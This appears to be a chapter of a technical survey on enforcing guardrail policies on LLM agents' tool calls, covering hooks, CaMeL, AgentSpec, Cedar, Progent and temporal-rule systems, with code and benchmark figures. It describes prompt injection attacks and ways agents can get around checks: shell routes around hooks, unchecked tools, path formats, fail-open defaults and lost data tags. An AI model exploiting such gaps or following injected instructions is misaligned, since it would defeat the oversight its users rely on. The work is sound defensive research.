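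A policy comparison can find cases that nobody thought of. If the tool checks whether the old policy allows every run that the new one allows, and searches short runs first, it finds a private read followed by a message to an address that begins with `backup@`. The reviewer then has to judge one run instead of all possible runs, and can do this without understanding the notation. Adding `!hasRead &&` to the new guard removes this counterexample. The tool will then report a run with eleven messages, at least one of them a backup copy, which the author meant to allow.

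Hurley and colleagues similarly suggest that tools could show reviewers unusual cases automatically, although they did not test this. Their results and Siu's suggest looking especially for runs that the policy wrongly allows, since people tend to overlook these. To check the leak rule, a reviewer could ask for any allowed run in which a message follows a private read. To check the message limit, the reviewer could ask for any allowed run with eleven messages.

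Such a query is only as reliable as the reviewer's understanding of it. Greenman and colleagues point out that if a system and its specification contain the same mistake, no counterexample will reveal it. To catch a mistake like the one in the chess contract, a reviewer should also look at a specific run with 101 messages, where counting the messages reveals the mistake.

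## Agent guardrails written as code

For an AI agent, the monitored program is a loop that connects a language model to its tools. The model only produces text that names a tool, such as one that sends e-mail, and gives its arguments. Ordinary software called a *harness* reads this text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Each tool call is an event with a name and arguments, like a method call in Java. A *guardrail rule* is a policy on these events that software outside the model checks before the tool runs.

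If a guardrail checks only tool calls, mediation fails when something relevant happens without one. In the coding agent Claude Code, a user can refer to a file with an @ sign, and the program copies the file into the prompt. Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, warns that no checks on tool calls run in this case. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, some tool calls themselves go unchecked. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails* page, the checks cover functions that the developer has defined, but not built-in tools such as the one for shell commands.

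A single tool call can also contain many actions. If an agent writes a script with one tool and runs it with another, the harness intercepts only two calls, but the script may read a hundred files and contact a server. *guardscope* (2026) cites ActPlane, a system that enforces agent policies inside the operating system. ActPlane's developers found that intercepting tool calls misses actions a program takes indirectly.

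### Hooks and callbacks

In Claude Code, a developer writes a guardrail as a *hook*, code that runs at a fixed point in the loop. The `PreToolUse` hook runs after the model chooses a tool and its arguments but before the tool starts. A pattern called a matcher selects which tools the hook applies to, and a handler makes the decision. In aspect-oriented programming, the matcher would be called a pointcut and the handler advice.

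The handler can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, or defer it so that another program can resume it later. It can also change the arguments. If several hooks return different decisions, the order of precedence is deny, defer, ask, then allow. OpenAI's tool guardrails can allow the call, skip it and give the model a message instead, or stop the run with an error. Both sets of responses resemble Polymer's suggestions.

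OpenAI's toolkit also has guardrails that check the user's first message. By default, they run in parallel with the agent, so the agent may already have used its tools by the time a guardrail detects a problem. To prevent an action, a developer has to turn off parallel execution or put the check on the tool.

This JavaScript function enforces the running example for a mail agent built on Claude Code. `Read` is Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool, and the mail tool's name is invented.

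```js
let hasRead = false;
let sent = 0;

const mailRule = async (input) => {
  if (input.tool_name === "Read" &&
      input.tool_input.file_path.startsWith("/private/")) {
    hasRead = true;
  }
  if (input.tool_name === "mcp__mail__send") {
    if (hasRead || sent === 10) {
      return { hookSpecificOutput: {
        hookEventName: "PreToolUse",
        permissionDecision: "deny",
        permissionDecisionReason: "No more messages in this session"
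      }};
    }
    sent = sent + 1;
  }
  return {};                       // no objection
};
```

In the run *send, read, send*, the first call raises `sent` to 1, the second sets `hasRead` to true, and the hook denies the third.

The hook counts messages while it makes its decision, which Polymer's designers warned against. Claude Code runs matching hooks in parallel, so this hook may count a message that another hook denies or the user refuses. The developer could count only sent messages by moving the counter to a `PostToolUse` hook, which runs after a tool succeeds. But several simultaneous sends could then exceed the limit, as in the chess game. Counting too early makes the limit stricter, which is the safer error here.

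After a denial, the model receives the reason and continues, and if it has a shell, it may try to send the message from there. The private file can also reach the model without setting `hasRead` if the model reads it through the shell or the user mentions it with an @ sign. The hook can be written to end the session at a violation, but the policy has to cover the other ways of reading and sending separately.

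A hook that checks paths also depends on their format. Claude Code turns relative paths into absolute ones before the hook runs, so an agent cannot avoid the check by writing `../private/`. But Windows paths contain backslashes, so a test for `/private/` never matches and the hook allows everything. The RSSOwl policy similarly checked only one kind of slash.

### When the check itself fails

A developer can also write a handler as a separate script that Claude Code starts for each event. Such a script has to keep its counters in a file or database, because its variables disappear when it ends. If the script crashes, takes too long or has a typo in its path, Claude Code by default continues as if the script had not blocked the call. Exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, does not block the call either, but exit code 2 does. Developers can reverse this default by setting `onFailure`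 to `"block"`. For functions like `mailRule`, which run inside the developer's own program, a timeout does block the call.

OpenAI's separate Guardrails library has a similar default. If a guardrail cannot run, the library treats it as having found no problem. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", although the term usually means the opposite in security engineering. These defaults keep an agent usable when a minor check breaks, but they also leave a security rule unenforced when its script crashes. Readers cannot see this in the rule's text, because the setting is elsewhere.

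Reviewers can also overlook mistakes in the code. A sample guardrail in OpenAI's guide uses a second model to check whether the user wants help with math homework, and is supposed to stop the agent if so. But its condition is `isMathHomework === false`, so it stops every request except math homework. Running the sample's test question, about solving 2x + 3 = 11, would reveal the mistake immediately.

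### CaMeL: policies that know where data came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, defends against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. It uses two language models. One sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, but never sees the contents of e-mails or files. The other extracts information from such material but cannot call tools. A plan might look like this:

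```python
notes   = read_file("/private/salaries.txt")
summary = ask_reader("Summarize this file", notes)
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", get_last_email())
send_email(recipient=address, body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the plan. As the programmer Simon Willison explains, it keeps track of which variables derive from which others. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the two tags it attaches to each value: the sources it came from and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a Python function that receives the arguments with their tags and allows or denies the call. A simplified policy for `send_email`, with invented helper functions, could be:

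```python
def send_email_policy(args):
    to, body = args["recipient"], args["body"]
    if not from_trusted_source(to):
        return deny("The address comes from untrusted data")
    if to.value not in readers(body):
        return deny("The recipient may not read this text")
    return allow()
```

This policy denies the last step of the plan because the address comes from an e-mail, whose sender could have replaced Bob's address with their own. If the user supplied the address, the second test would still block the message unless Bob is allowed to read the salary file.

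Unlike the leak rule, CaMeL's policy can allow harmless messages after a private read, because its events carry more information. But the function's inputs do not include a history of earlier calls, so the limit of ten messages is awkward to express. A policy author could keep a counter in a global variable, but would have to maintain it by hand, as in the hook. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore call CaMeL's policies "procedural and temporally local."

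The policy is only as reliable as the tags. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a way to lose one. The following lines reconstruct their example:

```python
rich  = True
guess = True
if balance > 1000000:
    guess = False
if guess:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("m@example.com", "rich")
```

If the balance is secret and above a million, the first condition sets `guess` to false and marks it as secret. The second condition is then false, so the interpreter never executes `rich = False` and never marks `rich`. The last condition therefore appears to depend only on public data, and the e-mail goes out. With a smaller balance, no e-mail goes out, so its arrival reveals that the balance is above a million. This illustrates Schneider's point about information flow, because whether the message leaks information depends on a branch that this run did not take.

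An attacker cannot directly dictate such a plan, because CaMeL's planning model does not read untrusted text. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value trusted. This flaw is simpler and more likely to matter in ordinary use. They traced both problems to the lack of a formal definition, since only CaMeL's Python implementation determines how tags spread. Aktug and Naliuka had made a similar complaint about PSLang.

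Tags can also disappear between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent handled the database text as untrusted, but put its summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted user input, and its planning model added a step that e-mailed the data to the attacker. The researchers ran the agents without data policies, so the failure was in the separation between planning and untrusted text. To fix this, they added a separate channel that passes untrusted values between agents with their tags. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the new channel.

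### What CaMeL's policies add, and what they cost

Most evaluations of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking or travel tasks while some of the data contains injected instructions. According to Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, CaMeL completed 67 percent of its tasks. Garby and colleagues later ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. For the attack tests, they combined each task with nine injections. The table counts only the runs that finished:

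| Result | Model | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Tasks completed without an attack | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| Successful attacks | MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped more than 99 percent of the attacks even without the Python policies. In about two thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The policies stopped the remaining attacks, but with them the agent completed little more than half as many tasks.

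This loss is not specific to Python. Garby and colleagues point to TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules in Haskell. On 21 messaging tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7. Some tasks require the agent to read a file and pay whomever the file names, and any policy that forbids untrusted payment details must block those tasks.

CaMeL's results also depend on how well a model can work within its interface. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacked runs that were safe but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message. An agent that gives up early does little harm, so a low attack success rate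 alone is weak evidence that a policy works well.

Attack success rates on older models may also overstate what a guardrail adds today. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 combinations of banking task and injection, and neither model followed the attacker even without a defense. A strict list of permitted payees could therefore only reduce usefulness, and it lowered task completion without an attack from 100 to 80 percent. These results show that a guardrail's benefit depends on the model, though 20 combinations of a standard attack are too few to show that such models are safe.

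### AgentSpec: declarative rules with predicates in code

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for guardrail rules. Each rule has a *trigger*, which is the event it applies to, a list of *checks*, and one or more *enforcements*. The rule fires if all its checks are true. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. In AgentSpec, the running example takes two rules, because the language has no "or":

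```
rule @no_leak
trigger SendMessage
check
  has_read_private
enforce
  stop
end

rule @message_limit
trigger SendMessage
check
  ten_messages_sent
enforce
  stop
end
```

These rules look as declarative as SPoX, but AgentSpec does not define `has_read_private` or `ten_messages_sent`. They are *predicates*, functions that return true or false, and someone has to write them in Python. A predicate receives the user's request and the *trajectory*, the sequence of the agent's earlier states and actions. In simplified form:

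```python
def has_read_private(user_input, trajectory):
    return any(step.tool == "ReadFile" and
               step.args["path"].startswith("/private/")
               for step in trajectory)

def ten_messages_sent(user_input, trajectory):
    return sum(step.tool == "SendMessage"
               for step in trajectory) >= 10
```

Neither predicate stores anything between events. Each re-examines the whole history, like the monitor in Ligatti's proof, so there is no variable an author could forget to update. The count still depends on whether the trajectory includes the pending action, which is defined outside the rule. In AgentSpec's formal definition, the trajectory ends before that action. If an implementation included it, the limit would stop the tenth message instead of the eleventh.

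AgentSpec can enforce rules about long histories because its predicates receive the trajectory, but later papers often treat it as weaker. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* groups it with defenses that inspect the pending call and at most one earlier flag, and *VIGIL* (2026) used approximations for policies that depend on distant events. These comparisons are fair to typical AgentSpec rules, but a rule's author can express almost any history-based rule by writing the difficult part in Python.

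AgentSpec's formal definition also does not specify the order in which activated rules take effect. If one rule stops the agent and another carries out an action, the result could depend on that order.

### Testing AgentSpec

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a robot arm, a self-driving system and an agent that writes and runs Python code. They first wrote rules by hand and then had OpenAI's o1 model write them. For the coding agent and the robot, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest.

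| Agent | Risky cases | Result with handwritten rules | Result with rules by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 750 instructions | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Robot arm | 250 instructions | Carried out no hazardous task | Precision 95.56%, recall 70.96% |
| Self-driving system | 8 scenarios | Obeyed the law in all 8 | Obeyed the law in 5 |

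Wang and colleagues report that the handwritten rules caught over 90 percent of unsafe code, but the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79 percent. The difference comes mainly from two categories in which the agent ran 58 programs that lacked the bug the instructions asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent. In one remaining category, they flagged only 3 of 25. When the rules flagged a program, a person decided whether to run it. The researchers played that role and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. The test did not include ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

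The robot test did include safe tasks, and the share of them the robot completed fell only from 58.62 to 54.26 percent when AgentSpec was on. One rule, which forbids pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of suitable objects, covered 96 of the 250 risky cases. Evaluating the predicates took only 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds on average.

For the rules that o1 wrote for the robot, precision is the share of flagged cases that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules flagged. By these definitions, the rules missed about 29 percent of the dangerous cases. But the paper also describes the 95.56 percent precision as the share of risky cases caught, which contradicts the stated recall, so the balance between missed dangers and false alarms is uncertain.

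Most of the mistakes that Wang and colleagues describe came from the predicates. One predicate recognized only the sensitive files named in the examples. Another, for a rule about lit candles, did not check whether the robot was holding one. A rule about dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering plants. In each case, o1 produced a valid rule with the wrong condition for applying it.

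Handwritten rules can also miss failures they were not written to catch. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested AgentSpec rules that list the permitted recipients and other targets for one group of tasks. The rules caught nearly every attack that led to an openly forbidden action in that group, but almost none in the other groups, where the tools and names were different. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) applied three general AgentSpec rules, against deleting files, sending data to websites and opening system files, to agents that drifted from their assigned role or goal. According to the paper, such rules do not target this kind of drift.

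### What a guarantee covers when a rule calls code

A tool can still analyze part of an AgentSpec policy by treating each predicate as an unknown that is either true or false. For the running example, it can establish that no message goes out while `has_read_private` returns true. If someone adds a third rule that stops a message when `!has_read_private` is true, the tool can report that the agent can never send a message, because either the new rule or the existing one fires whatever the predicate returns.

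The tool cannot prove the leak rule itself, because the proof depends on the Python code setting `has_read_private` to true after every private read and keeping it true. The four-page SAL policy, which called Java functions for its decisions, had the same limitation. The predicates and any data they use are therefore part of the trusted base. A programmer can test the predicates or prove short ones correct by hand, as with Polymer's `LeakRule`.

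Nikolaou and colleagues make a similar division in CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL. Before an agent acts, a program converts the agent's plan into a finite automaton and checks the possible orders of tool calls. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, remain Python functions that run later. The early check can reject a plan before the agent calls any tools, but it covers only what can be determined from the plan's structure.

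A rule can also call a language model to make the decision. A model can judge whether an e-mail sounds threatening, which no short Python function does well. Anthropic suggests using a model for decisions that need judgment, and Claude Code supports two versions. One sends a model a single question about the tool call. The other runs a second agent, which can take up to 50 turns to inspect files before it decides.

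A model's verdict weakens even the structural analysis, because the model may return a different answer to the same question each time. If one rule stops a message that a model classifies as suspicious and another stops a message that it does not, the two rules should together block every message, as they would with an ordinary predicate. But with two separate model calls, the first answer could be "no" and the second "yes", and the message would pass both rules. The harness could prevent this by calling the model once and reusing the answer.

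The model also reads material that an attacker may have written, such as the body of the e-mail it is judging. Tests can measure its error rate on a set of examples, but an attacker will look for cases outside that set. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that defenses that rely on learned behavior generally provide no hard guarantees.

A developer can limit the damage from a model's wrong verdicts by letting the model add restrictions but not remove them. In Claude Code, a denial from `mailRule` overrides any approval from a model-based hook, so the leak rule keeps whatever guarantee the ordinary code provides. A wrong verdict can only block a harmless message or fail to stop a harmful one that `mailRule` also allows.

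### Why developers write guardrails as code

Many rules depend on data that only the application has. In Wang and colleagues' main example, an agent must ask before it transfers money to anyone outside the user's family. Code can look up the recipient in the user's contacts, but a closed policy language would need someone to supply that information with each event. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small Python predicates to check tool arguments and database contents, and found that they could help an agent complete more tasks by stopping wrong changes before they became permanent. However, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested similar checks on the benchmark tau2-bench and found no significant effect.

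Code also allows responses suited to the application. A hook can remove a password from a message, prompt a manager for approval or send the model instructions for correcting its request. A declarative language could offer some of these as fixed options, but its designers would have to anticipate them.

Developers can test guardrail functions with the tools they already use for the rest of their software. They also know the language, and the models that increasingly write code for them can use it too. Garby and colleagues think their own agent was at a disadvantage partly because it had to write plans in a language no model had been trained on, while CaMeL's could use Python. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) has agents write programs in an existing language so that developers can reuse security mechanisms built for ordinary code.

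These advantages are greatest when an application has few rules. CaMeL has a separate policy function for each tool. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organization with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent functions that nobody reviews together. They recommend moving the common rules into a declarative language.

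## Agent guardrails written as declarative rules

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one candidate for such shared rules. AWS designed it for *authorization* (deciding what each user of an application may do) and now also applies it to AI agents' tool calls. Each rule in a Cedar policy begins with `permit` or `forbid` and specifies a *principal* (whoever makes the request), an action and a resource. It can add conditions on their attributes or on the *context*, a record of other facts about the request, such as the time.

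Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and a single matching `forbid` overrides any number of matching `permit` rules. Rules have no side effects and the language has no general loops, so every decision finishes and the order of the rules makes no difference. A Cedar author can therefore put a new rule anywhere in the policy, while the ConSpec author who added an exception for backup copies had to put the new line in the right place.

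### Comparing Cedar policies with a solver

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) chose Cedar's features so that a tool can translate policies into formulas that a solver can always decide. The translation is exact, so the solver neither misses a real difference between two policies nor reports a false one.

One example is a to-do list application. One rule permits all users to create lists and to view the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Suppose a developer replaces both with a single `permit` rule that excludes interns. The solver finds that only the old version allows an intern's request to view their own lists. The developer, who meant to preserve that access, can then correct the rule. For the policies of three example applications, translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

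Cedar's designers used the proof assistant Lean to prove the main properties of the language. A separate Rust program makes the decisions. The designers compared it with the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs, so it is strongly tested but not completely proved. In their own benchmarks, it made decisions 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego, a popular authorization language based on logical rules.

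### Cedar at the tool gateway

AWS offers Cedar for agents through the Policy feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The feature became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call it receives against the policy before the tool runs, so the policy does not apply to calls that bypass the gateway.

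A rule can refer to the tool's arguments and to details from the user's login token, such as a customer's tier. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the language model generates the arguments but cannot alter the token. The gateway also gives the agent a list of tools that excludes any the current policy would always deny.

Before a policy takes effect, the service checks that the policy's rules refer to real tools and parameters. A solver then looks for rules that grant or deny everything and for conditions that can never be true. When a developer attaches policies to a gateway, the solver checks the whole set for conflicting or redundant rules. By default, the service rejects a new policy if the analysis finds a problem, but AWS provides a setting that ignores all findings. The gateway can also log its decisions without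 enforcing them, a mode AWS recommends for testing.

### Supplying the history from outside

A Cedar decision depends on one request and the data that comes with it. To enforce the leak rule, trusted code outside the policy has to record what the agent has done and supply this history as context. With invented names, the running example becomes:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ReadFile", resource);

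permit (principal, action == Action::"SendMessage", resource)
when {
  !context.hasRead && context.sent < 10
};
```

The trusted code sets `hasRead` to true when it allows a private read, and adds one to `sent` for each message. In the run *send, read, send*, `hasRead` is true by the second send, so no rule permits the request and Cedar denies it. The code must finish each update before Cedar evaluates the next call, or simultaneous messages could exceed the limit.

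A solver can prove that this policy denies every message for which `hasRead` is true or `sent` is at least 10. It can also check later edits, and would find the same leak if someone added the exception for `backup@` addresses.

The solver cannot prove the leak rule, because nothing in the policy connects `hasRead` with reading a file. Establishing that connection takes a separate proof about the recording code, which for this example would be about as short as the one for Polymer's `LeakRule`. The solver may also report differences that can never affect the agent. If an author replaces `context.sent < 10` with `context.sent != 10`, both versions stop the agent after ten messages, because the counter starts at zero and rises by one. But the solver treats `sent` as an arbitrary number, so it reports that the new version allows a message when `sent` is 11. The chess contract needed an invariant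 for the same reason.

Keeping the history outside also makes some difficult rules easy to analyze. For Ray's daily cap on transfers, the recording code can keep the table of recipients and give Cedar only today's total for the current recipient. The rule then adds two numbers and compares the sum with the cap. The table may grow without limit, but the solver never processes it. ConSpec cannot express this rule, and AgentSpec would need a Python predicate for it. The recording code is still part of the trusted base, but it only stores facts, and many rules can share it.

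How an author phrases a rule determines what happens if the recording code fails to supply a value. A rule that looks up a missing value causes an error, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar then ignores the rule. In the policy above, ignoring the `permit` rule stops the agent from sending messages. But if the author had permitted all messages and added a rule that forbids them when `context.hasRead` is true, a missing `hasRead` would cause Cedar to ignore the `forbid` rule and allow the message. Cedar's validator checks rules against a declared list of attributes, so it can catch a misspelled name but not an application that later omits a declared value.

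AWS's published rules for AgentCore use the login token, the tool's arguments and the current time, none of which records earlier calls. A developer could keep a history of those calls in a Lambda interceptor, which HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes as custom code that runs before or after each tool call. Passing the history as a tool argument would be unsafe, because the model could then supply a false history that shows it has read nothing.

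### Progent: replacing the policy during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language whose rules also check one call at a time. A simplified rule might be `allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }`. Conditions can compare numbers, match text patterns and test whether a value is in a list. As in Cedar, `forbid` rules take precedence, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. It can respond to a blocked call by ending the run, asking the user, or sending the agent an error message.

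Progent adapts to earlier events by replacing the whole policy. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and may propose a new one after a tool returns a result. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an e-mail. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The tasks require reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes to allow the tools for both. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes to restrict posts to that name.

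A solver compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new version allows only calls that the old one allowed, Progent adopts it automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. An instruction hidden in an e-mail might cause the model to propose a new permission, but the solver would still classify the proposal as an expansion.

The paper's overview misstates this test. It calls an update an expansion only if the new set of permitted calls contains the old set and more, and treats all other updates as safe. By that definition, replacing Alice with an attacker as the only permitted recipient would be safe, because neither set contains the other. The formal definition and the algorithm correctly treat the replacement as an expansion.

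Progent could enforce the leak rule by withdrawing permission to send messages after a private read. The solver would accept this update immediately, but a language model would first have to propose it. To make the rule reliable, a developer would have to write the update as ordinary code, which again keeps the history outside the rules.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

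| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, without updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The paper's main result, 1.0 percent, comes from the setting in which the system approved every expansion regardless of the solver's verdict. The result shows that rules written by a model can stop most of these attacks, but it is weak evidence of the solver's value. Better evidence is that only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so a person would rarely have to review one.

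On ASB, another benchmark of injected instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task required. Handwritten rules stopped these too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that Progent does not address attacks on the text an agent writes to its user.

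### Rules about sequences of tool calls

Other recent languages can refer to earlier events within the rule. The leak rule looks roughly like this in three notations:

```
Temporal logic:      always (send → not once private_read)

Regular expression:  (send + other)* . (private_read + other)*

Datalog:             Deny(a) :- Send(a), HasSecret(a).
```

In the first rule, "once" means "at some earlier point". In the second, `+` means "or", `*` means "any number of times", and the dot means "followed by". The second rule therefore allows a series of messages and other calls, followed by a series of private reads and other calls. The third rule denies any send that carries secret data.

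*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses a temporal logic with time limits and variables for data. The variables let one formula restrict an agent to sending only to addresses that have appeared in received mail, however many there are. The study used MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic, to check the formulas against recorded runs, so it tests whether the rules detect harmful sequences but not how an agent behaves after a refusal.

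Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, created Agent-C, whose rules state what must come before or after a call. Simplified and with shorter names, one rule for a shop's customer-service agent is:

```
before(
  look_up(order),
  c: find_customer(email),
  output(c) != "not found" && state(owner(order)) == output(c)
)
```

The agent may look up an order only after identifying a customer by e-mail address, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C stores the inputs and outputs of all earlier calls and information about the tools' state. It adds each proposed call to this record and has a solver check whether the rules still hold. If they don't, it makes the model generate a different call. Agent-C's solver acts as a monitor because it checks one run at a time, whereas Cedar's solver covers all possible requests before the policy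 is in use.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of the same name that translates regular expressions into automata that also store the results of earlier calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and to answer a question from Bob. Each task begins with a search of the inbox, and the agent may switch between the tasks. When the agent makes its first search, Sapien cannot determine which task the search belongs to, so it keeps both possibilities. After the second search, either the first result belongs to the invoice task and the second to Bob's question, or the reverse. When the agent forwards Acme's invoice, only one of these possibilities fits, and Sapien discards the other. Schneider's original automata kept a set of current states in the same way.

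Sapien's conditions on arguments are Python functions, some of which call a language model for a verdict. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that languages designed for analysis restrict such conditions to simple equality tests. They dropped this restriction because Sapien evaluates conditions only at run time. A tool could still analyze the order of calls that a Sapien policy allows, but it would have to treat the Python conditions as unknowns, as it would for AgentSpec.

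FORGE uses Datalog, a database language in which authors define facts by if-then rules. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, define secret data with two rules:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
```

An event carries secret data if it is a sensitive input or depends on another event that carries secret data. FORGE keeps a graph of all messages, tool calls and results, and records what each may depend on. It treats whatever a model writes as depending on every message in the model's input. With a single agent, this rule has nearly the same effect as the original leak rule, because once the file is in the agent's history, everything the agent sends depends on the file. With several agents, the rule is more precise, because an agent that has received nothing derived from the file may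 still send messages.

A Datalog policy always produces a decision from a finite set of facts, and the time it takes grows only polynomially with the number of facts. Developers can also check a policy for contradictions and redundant rules before using it. Palumbo and colleagues concede that these analyses are not always complete when definitions refer to themselves, as the second rule above does. FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, including classifiers, which developers then have to trust as well.

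### Results on benchmarks

AgentDojo's tasks are short, while Toolathlon's are longer and involve many applications. The two versions of tau-bench test whether customer-service agents follow a company's rules.

| System and test | Safety, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, tau-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Followed the rules: 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
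| Agent-C, tau-bench, GPT-5 | Followed the rules: 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| FORGE, tau2-bench airline tasks, three models | No comparable figure | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| FORGE, tau2-bench retail tasks, three models | No comparable figure | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| FORGE, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Successful attacks: 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Sapien, AgentDojo, four models | Attacks possible: 100% → 4.8–6.8% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks |
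| Sapien, Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacks possible: 100% → 35.4% | Within 4% |

The safety figures for Sapien and FORGE measure different things, so the table doesn't show that FORGE is safer. For Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. For FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded against a real model, which resists many of them on its own. Under the same assumption as Sapien, a simple list of permitted tools left 13.2 to 17.3 percent of attacks possible on AgentDojo and 67.6 percent on Toolathlon. Rules about order and arguments help most on Toolathlon, where the attacks misuse tools that the task requires.

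Agent-C's gains in completed tasks arise partly because Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent also followed the policy. With FORGE, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0 to 77.5 percent on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent. On AgentDojo, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks with FORGE. A stricter policy on the same system, which refused important actions whenever untrusted text was in the agent's history, reduced completion to 33.2 percent. Both policies were written in Datalog, so the difference comes from what their rules require.

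Checking a call against a policy takes much less time than writing the policy. FORGE's median check took under a millisecond, as did Sapien's checks when they didn't consult a model. On Toolathlon, Sapien spent an average of 148 seconds per task writing the policy, out of 679 seconds in total.

### Rules that language models write from prose

Sapien and Progent have a model write a new policy for each task. AgentCore and FORGE can also translate English rules once, for long-term use. AWS reports that feedback from the solver significantly improves translation accuracy but gives no figures. Kamath and colleagues say that leading models can translate prose into Agent-C's language. Shi and colleagues tried several models as policy writers for Progent, and AgentDojo attacks succeeded less than 5 percent of the time with each. This is an indirect measure of policy quality, because a faulty rule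 affects the success rate only if a test attack exploits it.

Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out. On AgentDojo, 1.8 percent of these were possible because the model wrote a looser policy when the language could have expressed a stricter one, compared with 16 percent on Toolathlon. If the shares refer to all four models on AgentDojo and to the full Toolathlon test, they amount to about 4 of 3,796 cases and 12 of 212. Most of the other failures depended on the meaning of a text, such as whether a summary was honest, which no exact rule can settle.

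The models also wrote rules that were too strict. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked a call in 20 of the 388 runs without an attack, and 11 of those 20 runs failed.

A solver can find some kinds of mistakes without knowing what the author wanted. The examples below come from AWS and from Tiffany and colleagues:

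| Mistake | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule names a parameter that doesn't exist | A misnamed parameter left the real one unrestricted | A check against the tool's description |
| The rule can never apply | The customer must be in both the Gold and the Platinum tier | A solver |
| The rule always applies | The order must have at least 100 items or fewer than 100 | A solver |
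| Another rule cancels it | Gold customers may receive refunds under $100, but a second rule forbids them all refunds under $500 | A solver |
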